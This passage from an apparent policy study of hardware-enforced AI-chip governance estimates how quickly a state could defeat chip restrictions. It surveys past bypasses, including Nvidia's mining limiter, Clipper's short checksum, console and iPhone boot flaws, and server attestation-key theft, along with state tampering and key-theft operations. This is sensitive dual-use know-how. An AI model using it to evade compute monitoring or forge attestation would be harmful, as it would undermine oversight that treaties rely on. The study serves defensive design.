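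In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for games. A miner's income depends on the card's hash rate, the number of times per second it can repeat a certain calculation. On 18 February Nvidia announced that it would limit the hash rate of its next card, the RTX 3060, which went on sale a week later. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, explained that Nvidia aimed to make the cards "less desirable to miners", who could buy a separate Nvidia product instead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Limits RTX 3060 Hash Rate* quotes Nvidia as saying that the driver (the software through which a computer uses the card) would detect mining of Ethereum, a popular cryptocurrency, and cut its speed "by around 50 percent".

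The limiter also relied on the hardware. Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter, TechPowerUp reported.

This didn't help when Nvidia itself released a driver without the full limiter. The release was public knowledge by 15 March, 18 days after the card went on sale, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021). AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* quoted Nvidia as saying that a driver for developers had "inadvertently included code used for internal development". By Notebookcheck's figures, the driver raised the card's hash rate from 25 million hashes per second to between 45 and 50 million. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies remained freely available.

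Nvidia tried again in May. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle; Updated Drivers Required For Future* (2021) explains that RTX 3060 cards shipped from the middle of the month needed a newer driver and would not run the faulty one. At the end of the month, Nvidia began shipping limited versions of three other cards under the label Lite Hash Rate (LHR), as announced in its *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. These changes did not affect cards that people already owned, and a firmware licence would have the same problem after a faulty release.

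Fully removing the new limiter took about 11 months. NiceHash, a mining software company, announced in August 2021 that it could recover 70% of full performance. Wccftech says partial workarounds by NiceHash and a rival program, NBMiner, recovered 70% to 80%, enough for decent profits. On 7 May 2022 NiceHash claimed to be "the first to FULLY UNLOCK" the limiter, in a post quoted by The Cryptonomist. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reports independent confirmation. The claim did not cover two newer cards with a third version of the limiter, but NiceHash soon reached 90% of full performance on those, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

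| Date | Stage | Share of full hash rate |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Limiter launched on the RTX 3060 | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Driver released by mistake | 90–100% |
| August 2021 | NiceHash's partial workaround for LHR cards | 70% |
| May 2022 | NiceHash's full unlock, except for two newer cards | 100% |
| Mid-2022 | NiceHash's workaround for those two cards | 90% |

The partial workaround is probably more relevant to breakout than the full unlock. A state that recovered 70% of its chips' performance would need 4.3 months for a three-month training run (3/0.7). It would finish sooner that way than by waiting another nine months for the remaining 30%. Measured by the partial workaround, the LHR limiter lasted about three months.

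NiceHash's bypass was a class break, since miners only had to install a program. The company did not reveal how the bypass worked, and Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* suggests this was to make it harder for Nvidia to fix.

Nvidia had also chosen a kind of restriction that is difficult to enforce. The card had to run games at full speed and slow down only for one type of program, so users could try to disguise that program as something else. A usage limit that allowed a chip to run AI models but not train them would have the same weakness, although an operating licence that stops all work would not.

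Still, the limiter may have done much of what Nvidia wanted. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so miners had the full speed of most LHR cards for only the last four of the roughly 16 months in which they could mine Ethereum with them. A restriction can be useful even if it is eventually defeated, provided the thing it protects loses its value soon enough, but a treaty on AI would probably have to last much longer than 16 months.

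### The Clipper chip

The American government tried to build a restriction into encryption hardware in the 1990s. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The chip offered the public strong encryption, but the government held copies of the keys so that investigators with legal authority could decrypt calls. This arrangement is called key escrow.

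Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, describes how the system was supposed to work:

1. Two devices agree on a session key, which encrypts one call or message.
2. The sender's chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its own permanent key and puts it in a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF).
3. The receiver's chip refuses to decrypt anything until it has received a LEAF that passes a check.
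4. Investigators who intercept the call read the chip's serial number from the LEAF. Two federal agencies each give them half of that chip's permanent key, which they use to recover the session key.

The third step was the restriction, meant to stop people from using the cipher without giving the government access. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's permanent key, so it could not verify that the LEAF contained the session key. It could only check a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the other data. A random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.

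Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested this on prototype computer cards that the NSA had given him. The cards contained a related chip, Capstone, with the same escrow system. He did not open the chip or break its cipher, and used only the card's normal interface. Each attempt took 38 milliseconds, so the average time to find a false LEAF that the chip would accept was

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

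Sixty cards working together would take less than 45 seconds. Investigators who intercepted such a message would find random bits instead of the session key.

Blaze's method left everything else secure. It did not reveal anyone's messages or let an attacker forge signatures. He observed that it arguably made users more secure, because it removed the government as a possible eavesdropper.

The method was also impractical for live telephone calls, because a caller couldn't predict the session key and start the search beforehand. It suited email and stored files, where a delay of 42 minutes might not matter. An AT&T spokesman quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) also stressed that users could get at the LEAF on the card but not on a Clipper telephone. Blaze nevertheless expected that someone could write a modified program once and distribute it over the internet to people with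 no special skill. That would have been a class break, although every new session would still have needed its own search.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) replied in June 1994 that the designers had known about this kind of attack from the start (reproduced in Ferguson 1994, *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*). Manufacturers had at first opposed any checksum, because transmission errors would then interfere with calls. They eventually accepted one on condition that the whole LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The encrypted session key took up 80 of those bits and the serial number 32, which left 16 for the checksum.

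Blaze considered several remedies. Slowing each check to two seconds would have raised the average search to 36 hours on one card, but honest users would have noticed the wait. A limit on failed attempts would have let anyone who could add noise to the line shut down a receiver. A 32-bit checksum would have worked much better. At the speed he measured, the average search for each session would have taken about five years on one card, or a month on 60. How long the restriction could resist this attack therefore depended mainly on how many bits the designers had left for the checksum.

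The attack also took little time to discover. Blaze notes that Ken Shirriff had pointed out the possible weakness in an online discussion in January 1994, nine months after the announcement. If the designers understood the weakness from the beginning, anyone with access to their work could have had a working bypass from the start.

### Why Clipper failed anyway

Clipper had much bigger problems than Blaze's discovery. Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved in the dispute, including former officials, for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. Most gave the greatest weight to the technology industry's objection that foreign customers would not buy products whose keys the American government held. One former NSA official put more weight on court rulings and public opposition. None named Blaze's work as the decisive cause of Clipper's failure, and the government was still pursuing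 key escrow in 1997, three years after he published it.

AT&T's encrypting telephone also sold badly. It cost more than $1,000, and the government was its only major customer. Most of the units the government bought stayed unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. The programmed chip cost only $26, by Crypto Museum's figures, but software was making encryption almost free. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) thinks his paper may have sped up Clipper's end, but that Clipper would have failed even with a stronger check.

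Clipper shows how a restriction can fail technically, but it is poor evidence of how long one lasts in widespread use, because few people bought the devices and so few had any reason to attack them. Its commercial failure is still relevant to licences for AI chips, since a rival government may also refuse to rely on hardware that depends on keys held by the US government.

### Consoles and phones that held for years

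Restrictions on games consoles have a longer and more encouraging record. Consoles normally run only software the manufacturer has signed, and many owners would like to run pirated games or their own programs.

Sony began selling the PlayStation 3 in November 2006. In December 2010 fail0verflow, a small group of hobbyists, announced that Sony had made a mistake in its signatures that let the group calculate the secret signing key. This was a class break, since anyone with the key could sign software that existing consoles would accept.

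The PlayStation 3's restrictions lasted four years, but the group argued that few skilled people had tried to break them for most of that time, because Sony had allowed owners to install Linux. Serious attempts began when Sony withdrew that option, first from new consoles in 2009 and then from older ones in 2010. On this account, the console resisted determined attackers for closer to one year than four.

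The restrictions on Microsoft's Xbox One lasted much longer. The console went on sale in November 2013, and no public bypass gave owners full control until 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated one on the original model. His method disturbs the chip's power supply during startup and requires work on each console. Tony Chen of Microsoft said in a 2019 talk that the designers treated the owner as the attacker and tried to make a hack cost more than about ten games. Microsoft also gave hobbyists an official way to run their own programs, so the restrictions may have lasted twelve years partly because hobbyists had little reason to break them, as with the PlayStation.

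Phones have a more mixed record. When an iPhone starts, permanent code in its chip checks Apple's signature on the next piece of software. In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published an attack on this code that worked on every iPhone from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017). Apple could not fix the flaw in phones it had already sold, but its 2018 models did not have it. The attack did not by itself defeat the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that protects the owner's passcode and keys.

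The iPhone attack requires a cable and has to be repeated after every restart. This would be much less inconvenient for a government with a workforce than for one person with a phone. If a similar attack on an AI chip took one minute, 200 technicians could apply it to 80,000 chips in less than seven hours.

### Attacks on server processors in 2025

Unlike the protections in consoles and phones, trusted execution environments (TEEs) have to produce evidence for a distant inspector, because remote attestation depends on them. In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on the TEEs in server processors, all of which place a small device between the processor and its memory. Intel credits two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, to researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue and at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, respectively. WireTap needed less than $1,000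 of hardware and produced a key for signing false attestation reports in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

These two attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. On 28 October, four weeks after the disclosure of WireTap, researchers from the same two universities disclosed TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5. Chuang, Seto and four colleagues (2026) say in their poster *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could build the equipment for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000, which was at least 170 times too high.

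The team extracted an attestation key from a fully updated, officially trusted Intel server. With that key, they could sign false reports on any computer. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different machine as their own, which let them pass Nvidia's check while running AI workloads with no TEE protection. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers also extracted keys from AMD's equivalent technology.

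A stolen attestation key would be a serious problem for any agreement that relies on Nvidia's current attestation to establish what a data centre is running. It would not unlock a chip that checks its own operating licence, so it wouldn't necessarily shorten the rollout. It would mainly help a state hide forbidden work for longer.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report saying that the attacker must also compromise the core of the server's operating system, and that the attack takes three minutes. Having to compromise the operating system might stop a dishonest repairman, but it would be little obstacle to a state that runs the server.

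If a verifier accepted each key only from its own server, the state would have to attack every machine. With eight AI chips per server, 80,000 chips would need 10,000 servers. At WireTap's 45 minutes per server, 200 workstations running continuously would still finish in about 38 hours.

Intel (2025) responded to TEE.fail by saying that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, meaning that it does not claim its products resist them. Chuang and colleagues report that AMD takes the same view. They also say Intel has indicated that no microcode update (a correction to the processor's built-in instructions) can change how existing processors encrypt memory.

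Some companies that use TEEs have responded by checking that a server is in a trustworthy cloud data centre, or by accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. This seems sensible for a customer who trusts the data centre's owner, but under a treaty the owner is the party being checked.

Other attacks need no physical access. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists new attacks on server TEEs in each year from 2023 to 2025, including the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's system. In *TDXRay* (April 2026), Intel responded to another attack by saying that programmers could prevent it by following the company's guidance. The physical weakness, by contrast, remains until someone replaces the processors.

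### The record so far

| Restriction | Deployed | Publicly defeated | Attacker | Class of weakness | Class break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First RTX 3060 limiter | February 2021 | March 2021 | None needed | Maker released a faulty driver | Yes |
| LHR limiter, second version | May 2021 | August 2021 (70%), May 2022 (100%) | Mining-software companies | Software bypass, method undisclosed | Yes |
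| LHR limiter, third version | Early 2022 | Mid-2022 (90%) | Mining-software company | Software bypass, method undisclosed | Yes |
| Clipper key escrow | 1993 | 1994, on a prototype card | One researcher | Checksum too short | Yes, with a search for each session |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | December 2010 | Small hobbyist group | Error in the maker's signatures | Yes |
| iPhone start-up code | 2011–2017 | September 2019 | One researcher | Flaw in permanent code | Yes, with brief work on each phone |
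| Xbox One, original model | November 2013 | 2026 | One researcher | Disturbed power supply | No |
| Intel server TEE with DDR4 memory | 2021 | September 2025 | University researchers | Exposed memory traffic | Yes, if one stolen key is accepted from other machines |
| Intel server TEE with DDR5 memory | 2023 | October 2025 | Six researchers | Exposed memory traffic | Yes, if one stolen key is accepted from other machines |

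The survival times range from under three weeks to more than twelve years, so an average would mean little. The large share of class breaks is more informative. For most of these restrictions, applying the bypass to another device took minutes or less, and almost all the delay came before the first success. If governed chips failed the same way, most of that delay could occur during the covert head start and add nothing to overt breakout time.

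But hobbyists look for class breaks because they want something to publish, and mining companies such as NiceHash do so because they need a program that all their customers can install. Neither would spend a year building a laboratory to unlock 10,000 devices one at a time, but a state might. The table therefore probably overstates how often a state would use a class break and provides very little evidence of how fast it could carry out a per-chip bypass.

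All the attackers in the table had modest means by a government's standards. Several worked alone, and the TEE.fail attack needed less than $1,000 of equipment. A state could probably defeat the same products sooner.

The defenders also had modest aims. Nvidia tried only to halve the speed of one type of program, the Clipper designers knowingly accepted a short checksum, and Intel excluded physical attacks from the start. A mechanism designed to withstand a state could last longer than any of these. The Xbox One offers some practical evidence for this, because its designers took physical attack by the owner seriously and millions of potential attackers had the device.

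But Microsoft's target was only the price of ten games, about $600. A state might spend $100,000 on unlocking each AI chip, which is more than 160 times as much.

Like any collection of such cases, the table contains too few restrictions that nobody has broken, because these usually don't make news. Some may be well designed, and others may simply protect something nobody wants. Their absence makes restrictions in general look weaker than they are. The table also leaves out breaks that were kept secret, which makes restrictions look stronger. An intelligence agency that had found a way into the Xbox One in 2015, for example, would have had no reason to announce it. A statistical estimate based on these dates would have to allow for both omissions, and nobody knows how large the second one is.

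The dates are also a poor guide to how long a bypass takes to develop. The Los Alamos seal team timed its own attacks, but people who break commercial products rarely publish how many months they worked. The interval in the table includes the time before anyone seriously tried, which was most of the PlayStation 3's four years if fail0verflow is right. It can also include time after the attacker succeeded. For example, Blaze had a draft in April 1994, the newspapers reported it in June, and his conference paper was due to appear in November.

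Earlier work can greatly shorten the next attempt. TEE.fail followed WireTap by four weeks because the researchers were extending a method they already had. DDR5 servers had been on sale for more than two years by then, but that time does not measure the effort needed to defeat them. A state that had already broken one generation of governed chips might have a similar advantage against the next.

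## What states have shown they can do to hardware

The people who broke consoles and server processors generally wanted credit for it, whereas governments keep such work secret. What the public knows about state attacks on hardware comes mainly from operations that a victim discovered or somebody leaked, and the evidence varies a good deal in quality. Each case below therefore has one of four standings:

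- *Official*: a government or parliamentary body has published an account.
- *Documented*: leaked internal papers or surviving hardware support the claim, but the responsible government has not confirmed it.
- *Reported*: the claim rests on journalists' accounts of people or papers that outsiders can't check.
- *Disputed*: the supposed victims or culprits deny it, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

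### Soviet implants in typewriters

*Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), an NSA history, is the fullest official account of a state tampering with hardware. It describes how Soviet intelligence hid electronic implants in 16 IBM Selectric typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. The implants sensed the movements of the typing mechanism and sent the text by radio to a nearby listening post. The first bugged typewriter was on its way to Moscow in October 1976, and the NSA found the first implant nearly eight years later, on 23 July 1984.

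NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install an implant in half an hour, so installing all 16 would have taken perhaps eight hours. Designing them took much more effort. The Soviets produced five versions, moved from batteries to mains power, and hid the signals among those of local television stations. They could also switch the implants off while American inspectors searched the building.

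The inspectors nearly found the implants in 1978, when they discovered an antenna in the embassy chimney but never worked out what it was for. A technician also X-rayed typewriters that year, but checked only the parts that supplied power, which would not have revealed the implants of the time because they ran on batteries. The successful search followed a warning from another government, which had found a different Soviet implant in its own embassy. The NSA then took about 11 tons of equipment back to the United States, where about 25 people examined it six days a week.

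According to Maneki, Soviet agents most likely fitted the implants while Soviet customs held the typewriters. Treaty inspectors would face the same problem, since their cameras, seals and sensors would have to enter the country they were monitoring. The NSA's precautions with the replacement equipment are a useful precedent. It sent the equipment as diplomatic cargo, in plastic bags that it believed the Soviets couldn't reproduce and crates with microscopically marked staples. As far as the NSA knows, nobody interfered with any of it.

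### Devices altered in transit

The NSA has tampered with deliveries itself. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article from the agency's internal newsletter that became public in May 2014, describes the method. Staff intercept a shipment of servers or routers, take it to a secret location, install implants, repackage the devices and send them on to the customer. One shipment was going to Syria's state telecommunications company. After several months an implant connected back to the NSA, giving the agency access to call records from the country's mobile network. The article counts such operations among the most productive of the unit that runs them, but doesn't say how many devices the NSA altered.

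Der Spiegel reported in December 2013 that the NSA was intercepting packages on their way to customers, photographs later showed agents working on a Cisco router, and Cisco denounced the practice, according to *Cisco slams NSA for intercepting packages en route to customers* (2014). Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company began sending some equipment to decoy addresses, according to Schneier's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*.

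A leaked NSA catalogue lists an implant, already in use, that a non-technical operator could install and that cost $0 per unit. As with the typewriters, most of the effort went into development. But the agency still had to find and intercept each shipment, so the method suits a few valuable targets better than thousands of ordinary ones.

### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported a much larger operation, in which Chinese agents arranged for factories in China to add tiny chips to server motherboards sold by Supermicro, an American company. The altered boards reportedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

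Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's report. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. An outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered motherboard.

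The claim remains disputed, and it would be a mistake to use it as evidence of what China has done. The typewriters show that a state can hide a component in commercial equipment for years, but they don't make this claim more likely to be true.

### Keys stolen on their way to customers

Every SIM card holds its own secret key, and the phone network keeps a copy to recognise the card and encrypt calls. Gemalto, then the world's largest SIM maker, produced about 2 billion cards a year and had to send the matching keys to the networks.

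The Intercept (2015) published leaked documents describing how GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, collected such keys with help from the NSA. GCHQ searched the email of employees of networks and SIM suppliers, some of whom sent files of keys with weak encryption or none. In one two-week trial in the winter of 2009–10, six email addresses yielded 85,000 keys, or about 6,000 a day. According to The Intercept, GCHQ collected millions of keys in three months of 2010.

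After a six-day investigation, Gemalto (2015) concluded that an operation by the two agencies had "probably happened" and linked it to two intrusions it had noticed in 2010. But it said the attackers had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It also said that it had never supplied four of the 12 networks in the documents, including the Somali one that lost 300,000 keys, and that SIM suppliers had sent only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges that GCHQ counted.

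Outside experts doubted that six days was long enough to investigate. In The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2015), Ronald Prins of the security firm Fox IT said that a true forensic investigation of such a complex system was impossible in that time. GCHQ had also claimed in a slide to have the company's "entire network". How far the agencies got into Gemalto is therefore disputed. But Gemalto's objections are mostly about which company lost the keys, and they do little to weaken the documented finding that GCHQ collected keys in bulk.

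Each SIM card had a different key, so the theft shows that giving each AI chip its own key doesn't help if somebody can steal a file containing all the keys. SIM cards are especially exposed because the network needs a copy of each key. An AI chip's private key can stay on the chip, with only the public key shared, provided that no factory equipment retains a copy of the private key.

Stolen chip keys would only help a state forge attestation reports. The keys that sign operating licences and firmware are more dangerous, but there are far fewer of them and they rarely need to be sent anywhere, so they should be easier to guard. GCHQ's automated collection of SIM keys failed against Pakistani networks, where Gemalto says it used a secure transfer system. GCHQ already had some keys from two networks there, so the protection was incomplete, but ordinary precautions evidently helped.

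Replacing keys also helps. Gemalto pointed out that most of the prepaid cards in the affected countries lasted only three to six months, which limited the value of a stolen key. A key built permanently into an AI chip could stay useful to a thief for years.

### A supplier under secret control

A state that owns the manufacturer can rig hardware without having to intercept it. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and rigged its machines so they could read customers' messages. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* dates the rigging from 1970, and the company was still selling equipment well into the 21st century, according to the Washington Post investigation republished by the Daily Herald.

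Journalists reported the details from a classified CIA history they had obtained. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry has since confirmed the core of the story, finding that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company. The Swiss government learned of the arrangement only in late 2019, according to SecurityWeek. Swiss Parliament (2020) criticised the service for playing down the affair's relevance. Even when an intelligence agency discovers a compromised supplier, it may not tell the people responsible for an agreement.

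Neither the Soviet Union nor China bought from Crypto AG. States that expect to be targeted can often avoid foreign suppliers of encryption machines, but so few companies make advanced AI chips that avoiding a foreign supplier is much harder. The government with influence over a chip maker might also be the one planning to cheat on a treaty, using a weakness planted in its own governed chips.

### Reverse engineering

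An official account of the typewriter affair also describes how the NSA analysed the implants. The agency considered hiring a contractor but gave the work to its own engineers. They removed the circuit boards, drew diagrams of the logic and worked out how the implant encoded, stored and transmitted each character, although it contained a type of memory they had never seen. Maneki doesn't say how long this took.

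During the Cold War, Soviet-bloc factories went further and copied entire Western processors. By the end of the 1970s, the Soviet Union was making a copy of Intel's 8080, which was launched in 1974. East Germany followed in about 1980 with the U880, a copy of Zilog's 1976 Z80. Many of the copies survive, so these cases are documented. Engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, were so used to the copying that they etched a joke in Russian onto one of their chips for whoever copied it.

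These dates are a poor guide to modern chips. The Z80 had about 8,500 transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion, more than nine million times as many. But a state doesn't have to copy the whole chip to bypass a licence check. If it attacked Petrie's embedded off-switches, it could start with a single security block of fewer than 40,000 transistors, much closer in size to a Cold War chip. Once it understood that block, it would still have to disable thousands of them.

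Public evidence about the most advanced chips comes mainly from companies and universities. In September 2023 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart for paying customers, examined a new Huawei phone within days of its release and found that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process. In 2024 researchers at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute X-rayed a tiny piece of a 7-nanometre processor in enough detail to see its transistors. Both results show that outsiders can examine very small structures, but neither involved recovering the design of a complete AI chip.

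The RAVEN programme, run by a research agency of the US intelligence services, aimed to image every layer of a square centimetre of a 10-nanometre chip in less than a month. An H100 has about eight times that area, so a machine that just met the target would need up to eight months to image one, and the H100's finer structures would probably make it slower. A state could shorten the imaging by using several machines or by imaging only the part it cared about. Engineers would then have to reconstruct the circuit from the images in a form they could understand.

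Ansari thinks states can realistically reverse-engineer a chip completely, but does not estimate the time or cost. Most of the information needed for such an estimate is secret, including which chips government laboratories have already analysed, how long the work took and how often it failed. A defender could reasonably assume that a state is at least as capable as the commercial firms. It would be unwise to count on a design's secrecy for more than a modest part of the time a state needs to develop an attack, and FlexHEG removes much of that secrecy anyway by making the guarantee processor's design public.

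### From spying to breakout

Most of these operations were secret attacks on somebody else's equipment. A state breaking a treaty has an easier task in some ways, because it owns the chips and, once it has broken the treaty openly, doesn't have to hide its changes to them.

In other ways, a state trying to unlock AI chips has a harder task. The Soviets got years of intelligence from bugging sixteen typewriters, but a state would get almost no use from unlocking that few chips. It would also have to remove a restriction without ruining the chip's performance, whereas an implant adds a function to a machine that wasn't designed to resist it. None of the cases involves a state removing restrictions from thousands of its own chips.

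In the breakout formula, the capabilities affect different terms:

| Capability | Standing of the main case | Likely use against governed chips | Effect on breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting components | Official | Hiding signs of tampering; interfering with inspectors' sensors | Lengthens the covert head start, *H* |
| Altering devices in transit | Documented | Compromising monitoring equipment before it arrives | Lengthens *H* |
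| Stealing keys | Documented; extent disputed | Class break with a licensing or firmware key; false reports with chips' own keys | Shortens development, *D*, and rollout, *R*; false reports lengthen *H* |
| Controlling a supplier | Official, with reported details | Class break built in during design or manufacture | Moves *D* before the agreement and makes *R* very short |
| Reverse engineering | Official for the implants; documented for copied chips | Finding flaws, shared secrets or places to alter | Shortens *D* |

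Reverse engineering a single chip mainly helps the state plan a bypass that it must carry out on each chip, unless the work reveals something that the other chips share.

The cases also suggest that a state could keep work on a bypass secret for years. The typewriter implants lasted almost eight years, the SIM-key operation stayed out of the news for about five, and Crypto AG's owners kept their secret from most customers for decades. The worked timeline allows 12 months for development, which is short by comparison. These examples may overstate how easy secrecy is, because operations that failed early are less likely to be well known. But American inspectors repeatedly searched the building that contained the typewriters, while a bypass laboratory could be somewhere inspectors never visit. It seems prudent to assume that a capable state could finish developing a bypass before anyone noticed.

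### Ansari's three tiers

Ansari's analysis shows the same division between work on single devices and attacks on whole product lines. It covers companies (Tier 1), non-state groups (Tier 2) and states (Tier 3). Companies mostly look for weak firmware protection and flaws in the licence check, or disguise one kind of computation as another. Ansari thinks existing protections can in principle deal with these methods. Non-state groups can use commercially available equipment to disturb a chip's operation or extract secrets from its power use, but only on selected chips. States can also edit circuits and fully reverse-engineer chips.

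Ansari doubts that physical attacks scale to thousands of chips, even for states, and considers supply-chain compromise the greater danger. Gemalto made a similar point in its defence, saying that the agencies went after keys in transit because it was difficult to attack large numbers of SIM cards individually.

The argument about physical attacks is strongest when the state needs most of a large stock of chips. Suppose, for illustration, that altering one chip takes one instrument a day, the state has 50 instruments, and 80% of the chips survive. The state would get 40 working chips a day and need about five and a half years to produce 80,000. But within 25 days it would have the 1,000 H100s needed to cross the draft treaty's training limit, and in about 51 days it would have 2,048 chips, the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. Thousands of chips are therefore well within reach of a state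 with a good laboratory, even if the work is slow.

A state that needs only part of its stock can also tolerate losing more chips. If only 10% survived, producing 1,000 usable chips would take 200 days and use up 10,000, an eighth of a stock of 80,000. That survival rate would be terrible for a company, but a government in breakout might accept it.

Some physical attacks are also much faster than circuit editing. University researchers extracted a server processor's attestation key in under 45 minutes, and the Soviets needed about half an hour per typewriter. Neither attack would unlock an AI chip, but both show that physical work on a device doesn't always take days. Ansari's claim is reasonable for delicate edits to tens of thousands of chips but too strong as a general rule about what states can do.

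There is better evidence that supply-chain compromise scales, and Crypto AG is the clearest example. A state still needs influence over the design or manufacture of the chips it will later use, and it can't use this method on chips that have already left the factory.

Needing fewer chips also makes this route easier to hide. If a state arranged for 1,000 altered chips in a production run of a million, auditors who took apart a random 300 would have only a 26% chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). If those 1,000 chips were among 80,000 in the state's data centres, a random 300 from that stock would include at least one about 98% of the time. But the state would have to let the auditors choose the chips and destroy them.

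## Older chips that never had the mechanisms

A state with enough legacy chips, which lack the mechanisms, can train a forbidden model without altering any governed chips. If an agreement took effect today, nearly every AI chip in the world would be a legacy chip.

### The stock at the end of 2026

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second with how many an H100 can. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, and perhaps 16 million of those were running by then.

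Two growth rates suggest a stock of just over 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so chip makers must have added about 13 million that year, bringing the total to about 20 million. Epoch AI also estimates that annual additions have been growing about 2.5-fold each year, which would mean another 33 million in 2026 and a total of 53 million. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, 20 million would become 52 million by the end of 2026.

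Fifty million is a reasonable round figure, but it could easily be wrong by ten million or more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the uncertainty in most of its estimates at a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and its totals include chips that owners have since retired.

According to these figures, chip makers sold about seven eighths of the stock in 2025 and 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which reached high volumes only in 2025, made up half of the total by mid-2026.

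The table below applies recent shares to a stock of 50 million. The split by designer comes from Voronoi's *Ranked* and uses sales in the last quarter of 2025. The ownership share is Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025. The country shares come from Epoch AI's *AI chips* and cover everything since 2022.

| Group | Share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by Nvidia | 66% | 33 million |
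| Designed by Google | 22% | 11 million |
| Designed by AMD, Amazon or Huawei | 13% | 6 million |
| Owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle | 71% | 36 million |
| Located in the United States | 72% | 36 million |
| Located in China | about 10% | 5 million |

The American share of new computing power is rising. It reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter.

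China's stock is harder to estimate. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes an Epoch estimate that Chinese companies had 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* included both and estimated about 2.8 million. Later that year, a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About 1 million of those were in foreign clouds, and China would probably lose access to them in a breakout. The remaining 3.6 million is 45 times the 80,000 chips in the worked timeline.

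### What existing chips could support

The H100 can probably support a basic firmware licence and delay-based location checks. Blackwell chips can also sign the reports they send to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. The A100, which came before the H100, is older than any generation Fleet Intelligence supports.

Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei would each have to write their own firmware, and what it could enforce would depend on the security features of their chips. O'Gara and colleagues mention this variety of designs as a reason to make governance mechanisms adaptable. An agreement that covered only Nvidia's chips would leave out more than a third of the world's computing power.

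Such tools cover very few chips today. Even if each of the roughly 100,000 GPUs under Fleet Intelligence were equivalent to three H100s, they would make up about 0.6% of the stock. There is no public sign that anyone has put a large number of AI chips under an operating licence that a treaty could use.

### Gathering, connecting and powering the chips

A state that uses legacy chips has no bypass to develop, so D is zero in the breakout formula. The rollout time, R, becomes the time needed to gather, connect and power the chips.

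If the chips are already in one large data centre, R may be only a few days. Staff would stop serving models to users and load training software instead. If the chips are scattered, the state has to move them or train across several sites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says getting newly delivered chips running can take weeks or months, and moving old ones would probably take about as long. Much of that could happen before the overt clock starts, since companies move servers all the time.

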